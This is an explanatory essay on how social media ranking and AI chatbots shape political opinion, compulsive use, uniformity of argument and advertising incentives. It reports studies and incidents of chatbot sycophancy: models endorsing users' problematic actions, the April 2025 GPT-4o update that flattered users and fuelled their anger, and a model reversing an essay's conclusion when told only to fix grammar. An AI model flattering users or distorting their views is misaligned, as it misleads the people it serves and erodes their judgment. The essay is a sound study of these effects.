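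None of these ranking experiments changed affective polarization, which many people consider the main political harm of social media. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did change it in a 2025 study in *Science*. During the 2024 American election campaign, about 1,250 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved those posts up for some people and down for others.

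People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers made the change without X's help and without removing any posts, so a platform could easily do the same.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties may be too fixed to change much over a few weeks. But Piccardi's team changed them in ten days, so this can't be the whole explanation. A likelier reason is that switching on an entire algorithm changes many things at once. X's algorithm added entertainment, removed news and brought in activists from both sides, and these changes may have partly offset each other. Piccardi's extension mainly changed the amount of hostility.

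Piccardi's study shows that the amount of hostility in a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents, but it doesn't show how much polarization X's own ranking has caused. The two-point change it found is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over years of use. Milli and colleagues' results point the same way, since readers felt worse about the other side after seeing the algorithm's political tweets, but the study measured those feelings immediately after each tweet.

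### Compulsive use and young people

Engagement ranking can also do harm by keeping people online longer than they want. In the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to reduce their use than those who stayed on the chronological one. The switch had no significant effect on their well-being. More use does not prove harm, since some people stay longer on a feed because it is better.

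Stronger evidence of compulsion comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some people to use social media less and let others set limits on their own future use. Many chose limits, and those who had been paid to cut down still used social media less after the payments stopped. The economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 percent of social media use. These results are good evidence that habit drives much of that use, but the participants were adults, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of feed ranking from those of other features, such as notifications and messages from friends.

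Some of the best causal evidence on young people comes from Facebook's early years. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare colleges that got it earlier with those that got it later. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook had no algorithmically ranked feed at the time, and their evidence pointed to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which can happen without ranking. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that social media can harm young people than that engagement ranking does.

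Critics also question the size of the problem. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that many studies only show that unhappy teenagers use social media more, which could be because they were unhappy to begin with. Christopher Ferguson, another psychologist, combined the results of experiments on social media use and found no reliable average effect on mental health. But most such experiments are short and study adults or students, and an average near zero can hide serious harm to a minority. The evidence is too weak to show either that feeds are to blame for the general decline in teenagers' mental health or that they are safe for vulnerable children.

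American juries have nevertheless begun to hold companies responsible. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. That same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case brought by the state. The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers focused on the products' design because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury could accept design as a cause of harm separate from the posts themselves, but a verdict about one person's injuries is weak evidence of the average effect on millions of teenagers.

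In February 2026, the European Commission also reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommendation system. The Commission didn't have to prove that a particular child had been injured, because the law requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It treated ranking as one of several features that work together, which fits the evidence better than blaming the algorithm alone.

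### Would people do the same without the algorithm?

Some researchers think that users and the structure of social networks cause most of the harm. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested this idea in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) by simulating a very simple platform with no algorithm that predicted engagement. They gave each AI user a political identity and let the users post, repost and follow one another. The users still sorted themselves into partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more extreme voices spread further.

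The researchers then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and a feed that promoted posts with appeal across party lines. Most helped only modestly, and some made another problem worse. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme posts. In their account, the problems start with reposting. People share emotional posts, which makes the posters more visible and brings them followers, who see and share their next post.

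The simulation shows that this cycle can arise without engagement ranking, but it is weak evidence about how much ranking adds on real platforms. Its AI users run on language models trained partly on social media posts, so they may imitate habits that people developed on ranked feeds. The simulation also doesn't refute the experiments with real users. Milli and colleagues found more anger in the posts the algorithm selected than in posts from the accounts people had chosen to follow, and Piccardi's team changed people's feelings by changing only the order of posts.

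Evidence from real platforms also suggests that users' choices matter. Milli and colleagues point out that researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations gradually led people to extreme videos. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other websites. An algorithm can't be the main cause of a visit it didn't recommend, though it may have influenced the earlier decision to subscribe.

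It is hard to divide the blame between users and ranking, because the algorithm learns from what people click, and people follow accounts that the algorithm shows them. When campaigners write angrier posts to reach more people, those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people can't measure this effect, because everyone else is still posting for the old algorithm.

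## How do the harms of chatbots and feeds differ?

Several writers argue that chatbots will partly reverse feeds' effect on public opinion by drawing people back towards experts and one another. Tests of chatbots' answers support this more than the few studies of real users do. Chatbots and feeds also spread mistakes differently. A false post reaches some users and often attracts public replies, while a popular chatbot can give millions of people the same wrong answer in private conversations.

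### The case that they pull in opposite directions

The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that social media and chatbots shift influence in opposite directions. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his essay at length. Williams calls social media a "democratising technology" because it moved influence from experts and editors to ordinary people. He thinks this helped populists mainly by showing voters views that elites had kept out of the media and by making it easier to organise around them, and less through viral fake news. He calls chatbots a "technocratising force" because they move influence back towards expert opinion.

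Williams's first reason is commercial. A company that promises customers expert answers has little to gain from partisan or false ones, and it risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation if they cause harm. His second reason is that chatbots may explain expert opinion better than experts do. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he thinks they can answer each person's questions, stay patient with sceptics and avoid condescension. For example, someone who doubts a vaccine can keep asking follow-up questions without feeling stupid.

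In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews reaches a similar conclusion from the history of media. He distinguishes "diverging" media, which split a population's sense of reality, from "converging" media, which bring it together. The printing press was diverging because it spread Protestant ideas and let readers compare texts that contradicted each other. Social media is the modern example. Matthews expects chatbots to be converging because companies train them on very similar text and the chatbots treat everyone much the same until a user supplies some context.

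His example is a dispute on X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether a video showed her trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that the video did not show this, which displeased many of the conservatives who had asked. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

This is good evidence that Grok doesn't simply repeat what its owner's supporters want to hear, but the question was mostly about what a video showed. Chatbots agree less on questions about values. When the research studio Convovo asked for voting recommendations, Grok and GPT chose opposite parties nearly every time.

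### How the Financial Times tested the idea

Financial Times data journalist John Burn-Murdoch opened an analysis published on 28 March 2026 by grouping TikTok with the printing press, and chatbots with radio and television (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). Broadcasting was expensive to enter, so elites and experts dominated it.

According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss every topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched simulated users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots Democrats and Republicans prefer.

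On average, all the major chatbots nudged users away from the political extremes. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left about equally, and Grok nudged them towards the centre-right. A typical user would therefore move slightly left with GPT and slightly right with Grok.

Burn-Murdoch's analysis used simulated users, so it did not measure whether real people changed their minds. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated the nudge by averaging the simulated user's initial opinion, weighted at 80 percent, with the chatbot's answer, weighted at 20 percent. On a scale from 0 to 10, a user at 9 who got an answer at 5 would end up at 8.2.

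Rosen-Birch calls the weight arbitrary, and is right that it is an assumption. Burn-Murdoch cited experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to support it, but the chatbots in those experiments were instructed to persuade, and the results don't imply that every user moves a fifth of the way towards every answer.

The direction of the effect holds up better. Any answer milder than the user's own opinion pulls the average inwards, whether the chatbot's weight in that average is 20 percent or 2 percent. The analysis did measure chatbots' answers, and found them milder than hardliners' opinions. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair because Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots still pulled hardliners inwards when told the user's politics. But a persona introduced at the start of a conversation is a weaker test of sycophancy than months of stored memories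 about a real user.

### A small model of opinion

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what the argument predicts. Suppose five people hold the opinions 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. They all use a chatbot whose answer is at 4, and each moves 10 percent of the way towards it. A person at *x* moves to 0.9*x* + 0.4, so the person at 8 ends up at 7.6.

Now suppose the same five people instead use a feed that pushes each of them 10 percent further from the average. The person at 8, who is 3 points above the average of 5, moves to 8.3. The table measures the spread of opinion by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

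| | Opinions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 4.00 |
| After the chatbot | 2.2, 4.0, 4.9, 5.8, 7.6 | 4.9 | 3.24 |
| After the feed | 1.7, 3.9, 5.0, 6.1, 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.84 |

The chatbot reduces the variance by 19 percent, because every distance shrinks to 0.9 of its former size and 0.9² is 0.81. The feed increases it by 21 percent, because 1.1² is 1.21. These percentages would be the same for any starting opinions.

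Chatbots and feeds also produce different errors. Suppose the question has a correct answer of 5. At first, the five people's mistakes cancel out and their average is right. The chatbot is wrong by 1 point and passes a tenth of that error to everyone, so the average becomes wrong by 0.1, even though people agree more. The feed makes four of the five people more wrong but leaves the average correct. Pooling many judgments, as elections and markets do, can partly correct scattered mistakes but not a mistake that everyone shares.

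The effect also depends on how many chatbots there are. If people on the left used a chatbot at 4 and people on the right used one at 6, the extremes would still shrink. But with enough repetition, the population would settle into two camps 2 points apart. Burn-Murdoch's results for Grok and its rivals suggest that a mild version of this split could occur if people choose chatbots by party.

Real feeds don't fit the model well. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, it moved people's opinions to the right but did not change affective polarization. In the model, this would mean adding the same amount to everyone's opinion, which changes the average but not the spread. A feed can therefore pass on a shared error, as a chatbot can.

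### What happened to real users

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting rules and energy, while a control group talked about travel. Nobody told the chatbots to persuade. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts.

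On average, the chatbots moved people's opinions in similar directions to the deliberative polls. This supports Williams, since people in those polls also hear from experts. But the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after the chatbot conversations, but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not detectably change after the chatbot conversations.

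The rise in spread is weak evidence of harm, because the difference from the control group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). It still counts against the prediction that chatbots draw people together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy could be the reason, since a chatbot contradicts its user less than a neighbour with opposing views would.

A small change to the model shows how the average and the spread can behave so differently. Suppose the chatbot still pulls everyone towards 4, but each conversation also moves its user up or down by a random amount. In the example, random movements with a standard deviation of about 0.87 points would cancel out the whole reduction in variance, and larger ones would increase the spread. So users won't necessarily converge when the chatbot's answers do.

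The study also found no reliable difference between the six chatbots' effects on opinion. That doesn't fit the contrast the Financial Times reported between Grok and its rivals, though the researchers left out immigration, a subject on which Grok's writing has stood out.

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) scored millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum by how closely their phrases matched those of liberal or conservative speakers in Congress. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The change was large enough to move the median user on each side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

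The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed more signs of AI help. Comments that looked AI-assisted were more likely to adopt the position of the post they answered. Such comments soften disagreement between opponents but reinforce agreement between allies, and the second effect was stronger. If this is right, sycophancy can polarize a forum even though the chatbot favours neither side.

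There are several reasons for caution. Reddit doesn't record who used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. AI may also make comments sound more like speeches, which could raise a score based on congressional phrases without changing anyone's opinion. Hostility also fell in comments the researchers classed as human-written. They see this as a change in the forum's norms, but something unrelated, such as stricter moderation, might have caused it.

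### Chatbots and feeds compared

Whether opinions spread out or draw together is only one way to compare the two. The table covers six others.

| | Chatbot | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | The company's model | Users, news outlets and advertisers |
| What the system aims for | Answers that raters prefer and that follow the company's rules | Posts that will probably get a reaction |
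| Who gets the same material | Most people who ask the same question get similar answers | Each user gets a different selection |
| Whether a source is visible | Sometimes, as a link or a name | Usually, as the name of an account |
| Who answers for errors | The company, whose model wrote them | First the person who posted, then the platform for its design |
| How outsiders can audit it | By asking many questions, though they can't see private conversations | By collecting real users' feeds, though many posts are public |

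Chatbots may stop giving everyone similar answers. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* warns that a personal chatbot could repackage all information to match one user's tastes and background, leaving each person alone in a separate bubble. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) raises a similar worry about chatbot memory. Memory had only a tiny effect on ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton test before the midterms, but companies are investing heavily in it, so this difference between chatbots and feeds could shrink.

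A visible source gives readers a reason to doubt a claim. Someone who sees a claim about a candidate from an account called "PatriotEagle1776" can guess at the account's motives. In a chatbot's summary, the same claim appears in the same calm tone as everything else. Columbia Journalism Review notes that a chatbot may reproduce a newspaper's text without credit, or mix real reporting with invented quotes. A visible source can also mislead readers, as when partisan sites imitate local newspapers.

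Responsibility is clearer for chatbots, at least in principle. A platform can say that its users wrote the posts, but a chatbot company can't as easily attribute a harmful sentence to someone else. Matthews thinks the prospect of large payouts is already encouraging companies to train their models not to support users' delusions. This is an advantage of having a single author, and it supports Williams's argument about incentives.

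Outsiders can test chatbots more easily than feeds. The Swedish election study tested six models without needing any company's permission or any volunteers, whereas researchers who study a feed usually have to recruit users and record what each one sees. However, posts on a feed are often public, so a journalist can find a viral lie and trace who shared it. A harmful chatbot conversation usually becomes known only if the user or the company reveals it.

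### When every chatbot makes the same argument

A chatbot can narrow public debate without saying anything false. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 New York Times debates with essays by GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models. In the basic test, the models saw only the debate question. A main argument counted as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same argument in that debate. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3 percent were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'.

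One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. Others wrote about how handwashing saves lives, how advertisers exploited social anxieties, or what religious purification rituals are for. The models' argument was reasonable, but a reader who consulted all five would have seen only one position.

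The newspaper invited its writers, and editors presumably wanted people who would disagree. Nine randomly chosen readers would probably have repeated each other more, so the comparison exaggerates how varied ordinary opinion is. But the editors' selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 percentage points. The writers also differed more than the models did in how they supported an argument. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'.

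Asking for variety helps only partly. When the researchers told a model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, it typically covered about half of the distinct arguments people had made. All five models together covered 73.9 percent, including nearly every argument that several people had made, but they missed about a third of those that only one person had made. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes chatbots that speak in several voices instead of one. These results suggest that such a design would add variety but still miss many of the more unusual arguments.

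People may also express fewer opinions when a chatbot helps them write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to feel that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But they had chosen to rely on the chatbot, and people with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to do so.

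A second test avoids that problem. The researchers gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models made larger changes that all shifted the essays in a similar direction, whereas the students' small changes went in different directions. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite.

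Similar habits can affect an institution's decisions. An earlier analysis found that AI had written or heavily edited 21 percent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. One careless reviewer affects a few papers, but if many reviewers use the same few models, those models' biases can influence which research a whole field rewards.

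It is much harder to show that public discussion as a whole has become more uniform. Researchers often measure this by converting each text into a list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that one common version of this method mostly tracks text length. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments changed far less.

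To check that result, the two researchers replaced each comment with a random one that resembled it only in length. The random comments still reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Once the researchers corrected for length, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. They also found that a standard correction can reverse a real effect, so fixing the older studies won't be simple. Their criticism applies mainly to studies that follow a website over time, and it does not undermine the findings of Kim and colleagues, who compared arguments rather than lists of numbers.

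Experiments can show how one AI system influences many writers. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two experiments on simulated platforms, in which summaries of a discussion improved the quality of users' comments but also made their wording more like the summary's. Because the summaries caused both effects, a platform can't easily get the better comments without losing some variety.

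*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines what happens when one AI model edits messages across a whole social network. It builds on a classic model in which people repeatedly adopt the average of their neighbours' opinions. In the simplest case, if the AI moved every message 0.1 points to the right, the whole group would be one point further right after ten rounds, though no single edit would look suspicious. Real people hold on to their opinions and would probably resist, so this calculation illustrates how a small bias can build up but doesn't estimate how fast.

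### Haven't news and reference books always been centralised?

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that chatbots threaten the variety in how people write, see the world and reason. They also worry that the few rich, politically influential companies that control the models could deliberately shift what hundreds of millions of people read. A feed's owner has similar power over which posts people see, but the people who write the posts can still disagree with the owner.

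One could reply that societies have lived with centralised information before. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) points out that on a typical evening in the 1960s, about 90 percent of American news viewers watched one of three networks. The networks wanted the largest possible audience and relied on official sources, so they presented a narrow range of respectable opinion. Viewers shared a basic picture of the facts and largely trusted institutions. Encyclopaedias also gave every reader the same account of a subject, and few people considered this a threat to independent thought.

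Television supports both sides of the argument. Vox acknowledges that the same shared trust helped the American government wage war in Vietnam on false pretences. Matthews adds that in 1961 the head of CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith's view was respectable enough to broadcast. A centralised medium can correct itself, but until it does, people with a good argument may have no way to reach the large audience that feeds, despite their faults, offer them.

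Sourati and colleagues distinguish chatbots from schools, books and search engines by how much people must do for themselves. Schools, books and search engines provide information or methods that people must absorb and apply in their own way, while a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning, already put into words. This difference matters when someone asks for a complete essay, but much less when they ask for a date or a definition.

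Chatbots are also harder to check than earlier centralised media. Everyone who watched a network's evening news saw the same programme, so a critic could point to a mistake that other viewers had seen. Readers of an encyclopaedia can likewise look up the same entry and write to the editor about an error. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so a user who received a wrong one may never learn that others complained about the same mistake.

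Uniformity also has benefits. Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardisation makes it easier for people to cooperate, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against dialects. A chatbot that rewrites a job application in Standard American English might protect the applicant from the bias that Hofmann and colleagues found, but it would also hide how the applicant writes. Moving everyone towards expert opinion is an improvement when the experts are right. But according to Hvylya, Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots may reduce the diversity of ideas in society.

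Roper objects that society would be exchanging one set of media owners for another that has less interest in holding the powerful to account. Roper's alternative to depending on these companies is open models and decentralised infrastructure. Open models would make it harder for any one company to control what people read. They would do less to reduce uniformity, because models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, two companies that release downloadable models, produced the same argument about cleanliness as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

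## Are chatbots taking on the incentives of social media?

To some extent they are. ChatGPT has carried advertising since February 2026, although ads bring in only about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Chatbots flattered users even before ChatGPT had ads, because developers trained them on people's approval. However, the one political effect of this kind that researchers have measured is very small in ordinary use.

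### The advertising argument

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (June 2026), Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel respond to the claim that chatbots will moderate public opinion. Their argument starts in 2009, when Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one that ranked posts by popularity. Facebook sold ads, so it earned more the longer people stayed, and Twitter and YouTube did something similar. None of these companies set out to polarize anyone, but outrage held people's attention, ranking amplified it, and users who got likes for angry posts learned to write more of them.

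Brady and Finkel expect chatbots to repeat the pattern of social media, with flattery in place of outrage. Chatbots are already prone to sycophancy. A company that depends on ad revenue gains from longer and more frequent conversations, and agreeing with users is an easy way to get them. Users would come away surer of their own views and more contemptuous of their opponents. When OpenAI introduced ads, it promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Brady and Finkel think this misses the point, because a long series of product decisions, each meant to keep people coming back, could have the same result without any advertiser influencing an answer.

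One of their examples, broadcast television, weakens the argument. They write that the business model worked the same way there, but the big American networks depended on advertising and stayed moderate, because they showed everyone the same programme and couldn't risk offending half the audience. Advertising rewards companies for getting attention, but whether they get it by flattering people's politics depends on whether they can give each person something different, as they can with a feed or a chatbot with memory. The argument is therefore more convincing about personalised chatbots than about advertising in general.

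Chatbot ads may also make money differently from ads in a feed. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. This is closer to a search engine, where one question from someone about to buy a kitchen is worth more than an hour of idle chat. But if a company infers what people might buy from the whole conversation, as Google seems to be planning for Gemini, longer conversations become more valuable again.

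### Where the money comes from now

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. Its annualized revenue passed $100 million within six weeks of the launch and reached $1 billion by the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August. Annualized revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualized figures project revenue from a recent period over twelve months, so one good shopping week can inflate them.

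OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Ads therefore make up about 6 percent of revenue, or 4 percent at the pre-holiday pace. The rest comes mainly from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay by usage.

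Ads look more important when measured by users rather than revenue. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that 100 million of them pay, so roughly nine in ten could be shown ads. OpenAI also needs the money. Its total revenue has hardly moved in two months and is about 20 percent below its own target, and it expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year. Advertising is one of the few parts of the business that it can describe as "scaling rapidly".

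Subscriptions create a different incentive. Subscribers who stop finding ChatGPT useful will cancel, so OpenAI wants them to keep coming back. But because they pay a flat monthly fee, each extra conversation uses computing power without bringing in more revenue. The ideal subscriber is therefore satisfied but doesn't use ChatGPT heavily. With ads, an extra conversation can earn enough to cover its cost.

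Other companies are in different positions. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic dominates the market for business customers. Meta uses what people tell its AI assistant to target ads on its other platforms, so it can profit from a conversation without showing an ad in it. Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. Brady and Finkel write that Google told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini this year, but in December it was still hiring an engineering director to develop them. The job listing, described in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026), mentions using context from several messages to choose relevant ads. Google later made the job title less explicit but didn't change the description.

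### How approval turns into flattery

A chatbot can become sycophantic even without an advertising business behind it. Post-training scores a model's answers with a formula that combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind these signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

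As in a feed, a lot depends on the weights. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model produces a frank answer and a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) If approval counts for 10 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.78 to 0.72. If it counts for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.72. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than 25 percent, and an engineer could pass that point while trying to make the chatbot more pleasant to use.

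Paid raters can cause the same problem. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that human raters and the reward models trained on their judgments sometimes scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

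The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive results. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version.

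OpenAI later admitted that launching the update had been "the wrong call". In its first note on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is OpenAI's description of its own mistake, but it is unflattering enough to be believable. Much as with social media feeds, a company measured immediate reactions because they were easy to measure, and got more of whatever produced them. But advertising can't have been the direct cause, because this happened more than nine months before ChatGPT had ads. And a company that cared only about engagement might have kept the update, since test users had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

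### People prefer a chatbot that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on how flattery affects users. The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of problematic actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

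Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. In one case, described by The Decoder, someone had left their trash hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

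The percentage for advice covers only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model was 885 of 3,027. For the Reddit posts, the models had to choose one of two verdicts, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A model that guessed at random would also have sided with the writer half the time, so this test can't distinguish flattery from poor judgment.

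The team's three experiments, with 2,405 Americans, are more informative. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, try to improve the situation or change something about themselves.

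The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on scales of about seven points.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
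| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, sycophantic replies reduced participants' willingness to make amends by about 10 percent and raised their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 13 percent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the difference.

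In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when the researchers attributed it to an AI instead of a person, but it swayed them just as much. Some participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", about as often as others described the critical one that way.

The main weakness is that nobody in the live chats talked to a chatbot that was honest and tactful. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical version making people feel guilty, which would help explain why they were less keen to return to it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral version, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval.

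The important step in Brady and Finkel's argument is that flattery leads people to keep using a chatbot. The *Science* study supports this, but only with what people said they would do after one reply or conversation. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, however, sycophancy made people trust an assistant less. Perhaps people notice flattery more easily when they can check the facts than when it concerns their own behaviour. The disputes in the *Science* study were also personal, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot would be as quick to endorse someone's politics.

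### Does ChatGPT lean towards its user's party?

A chatbot that flattered people politically would give Democrats and Republicans different answers to the same question. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy checked for this in an audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

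The participants told the researchers about their party, their ideology and how they planned to vote. The researchers didn't give this information to ChatGPT, so anything it had about a user's politics could come only from earlier conversations. A browser extension then sent election questions through each person's account. Some were about the candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or a local Trump rally. Others asked for advice, such as which Senate candidate in Texas to choose if the cost of living mattered most.

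ChatGPT was asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repetition matters because ChatGPT words its answer differently every time, so two answers can differ in slant by chance. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being given the memory setting.

Two answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more when one was written with memory than when neither was. Answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This seemed to come from what they emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation.

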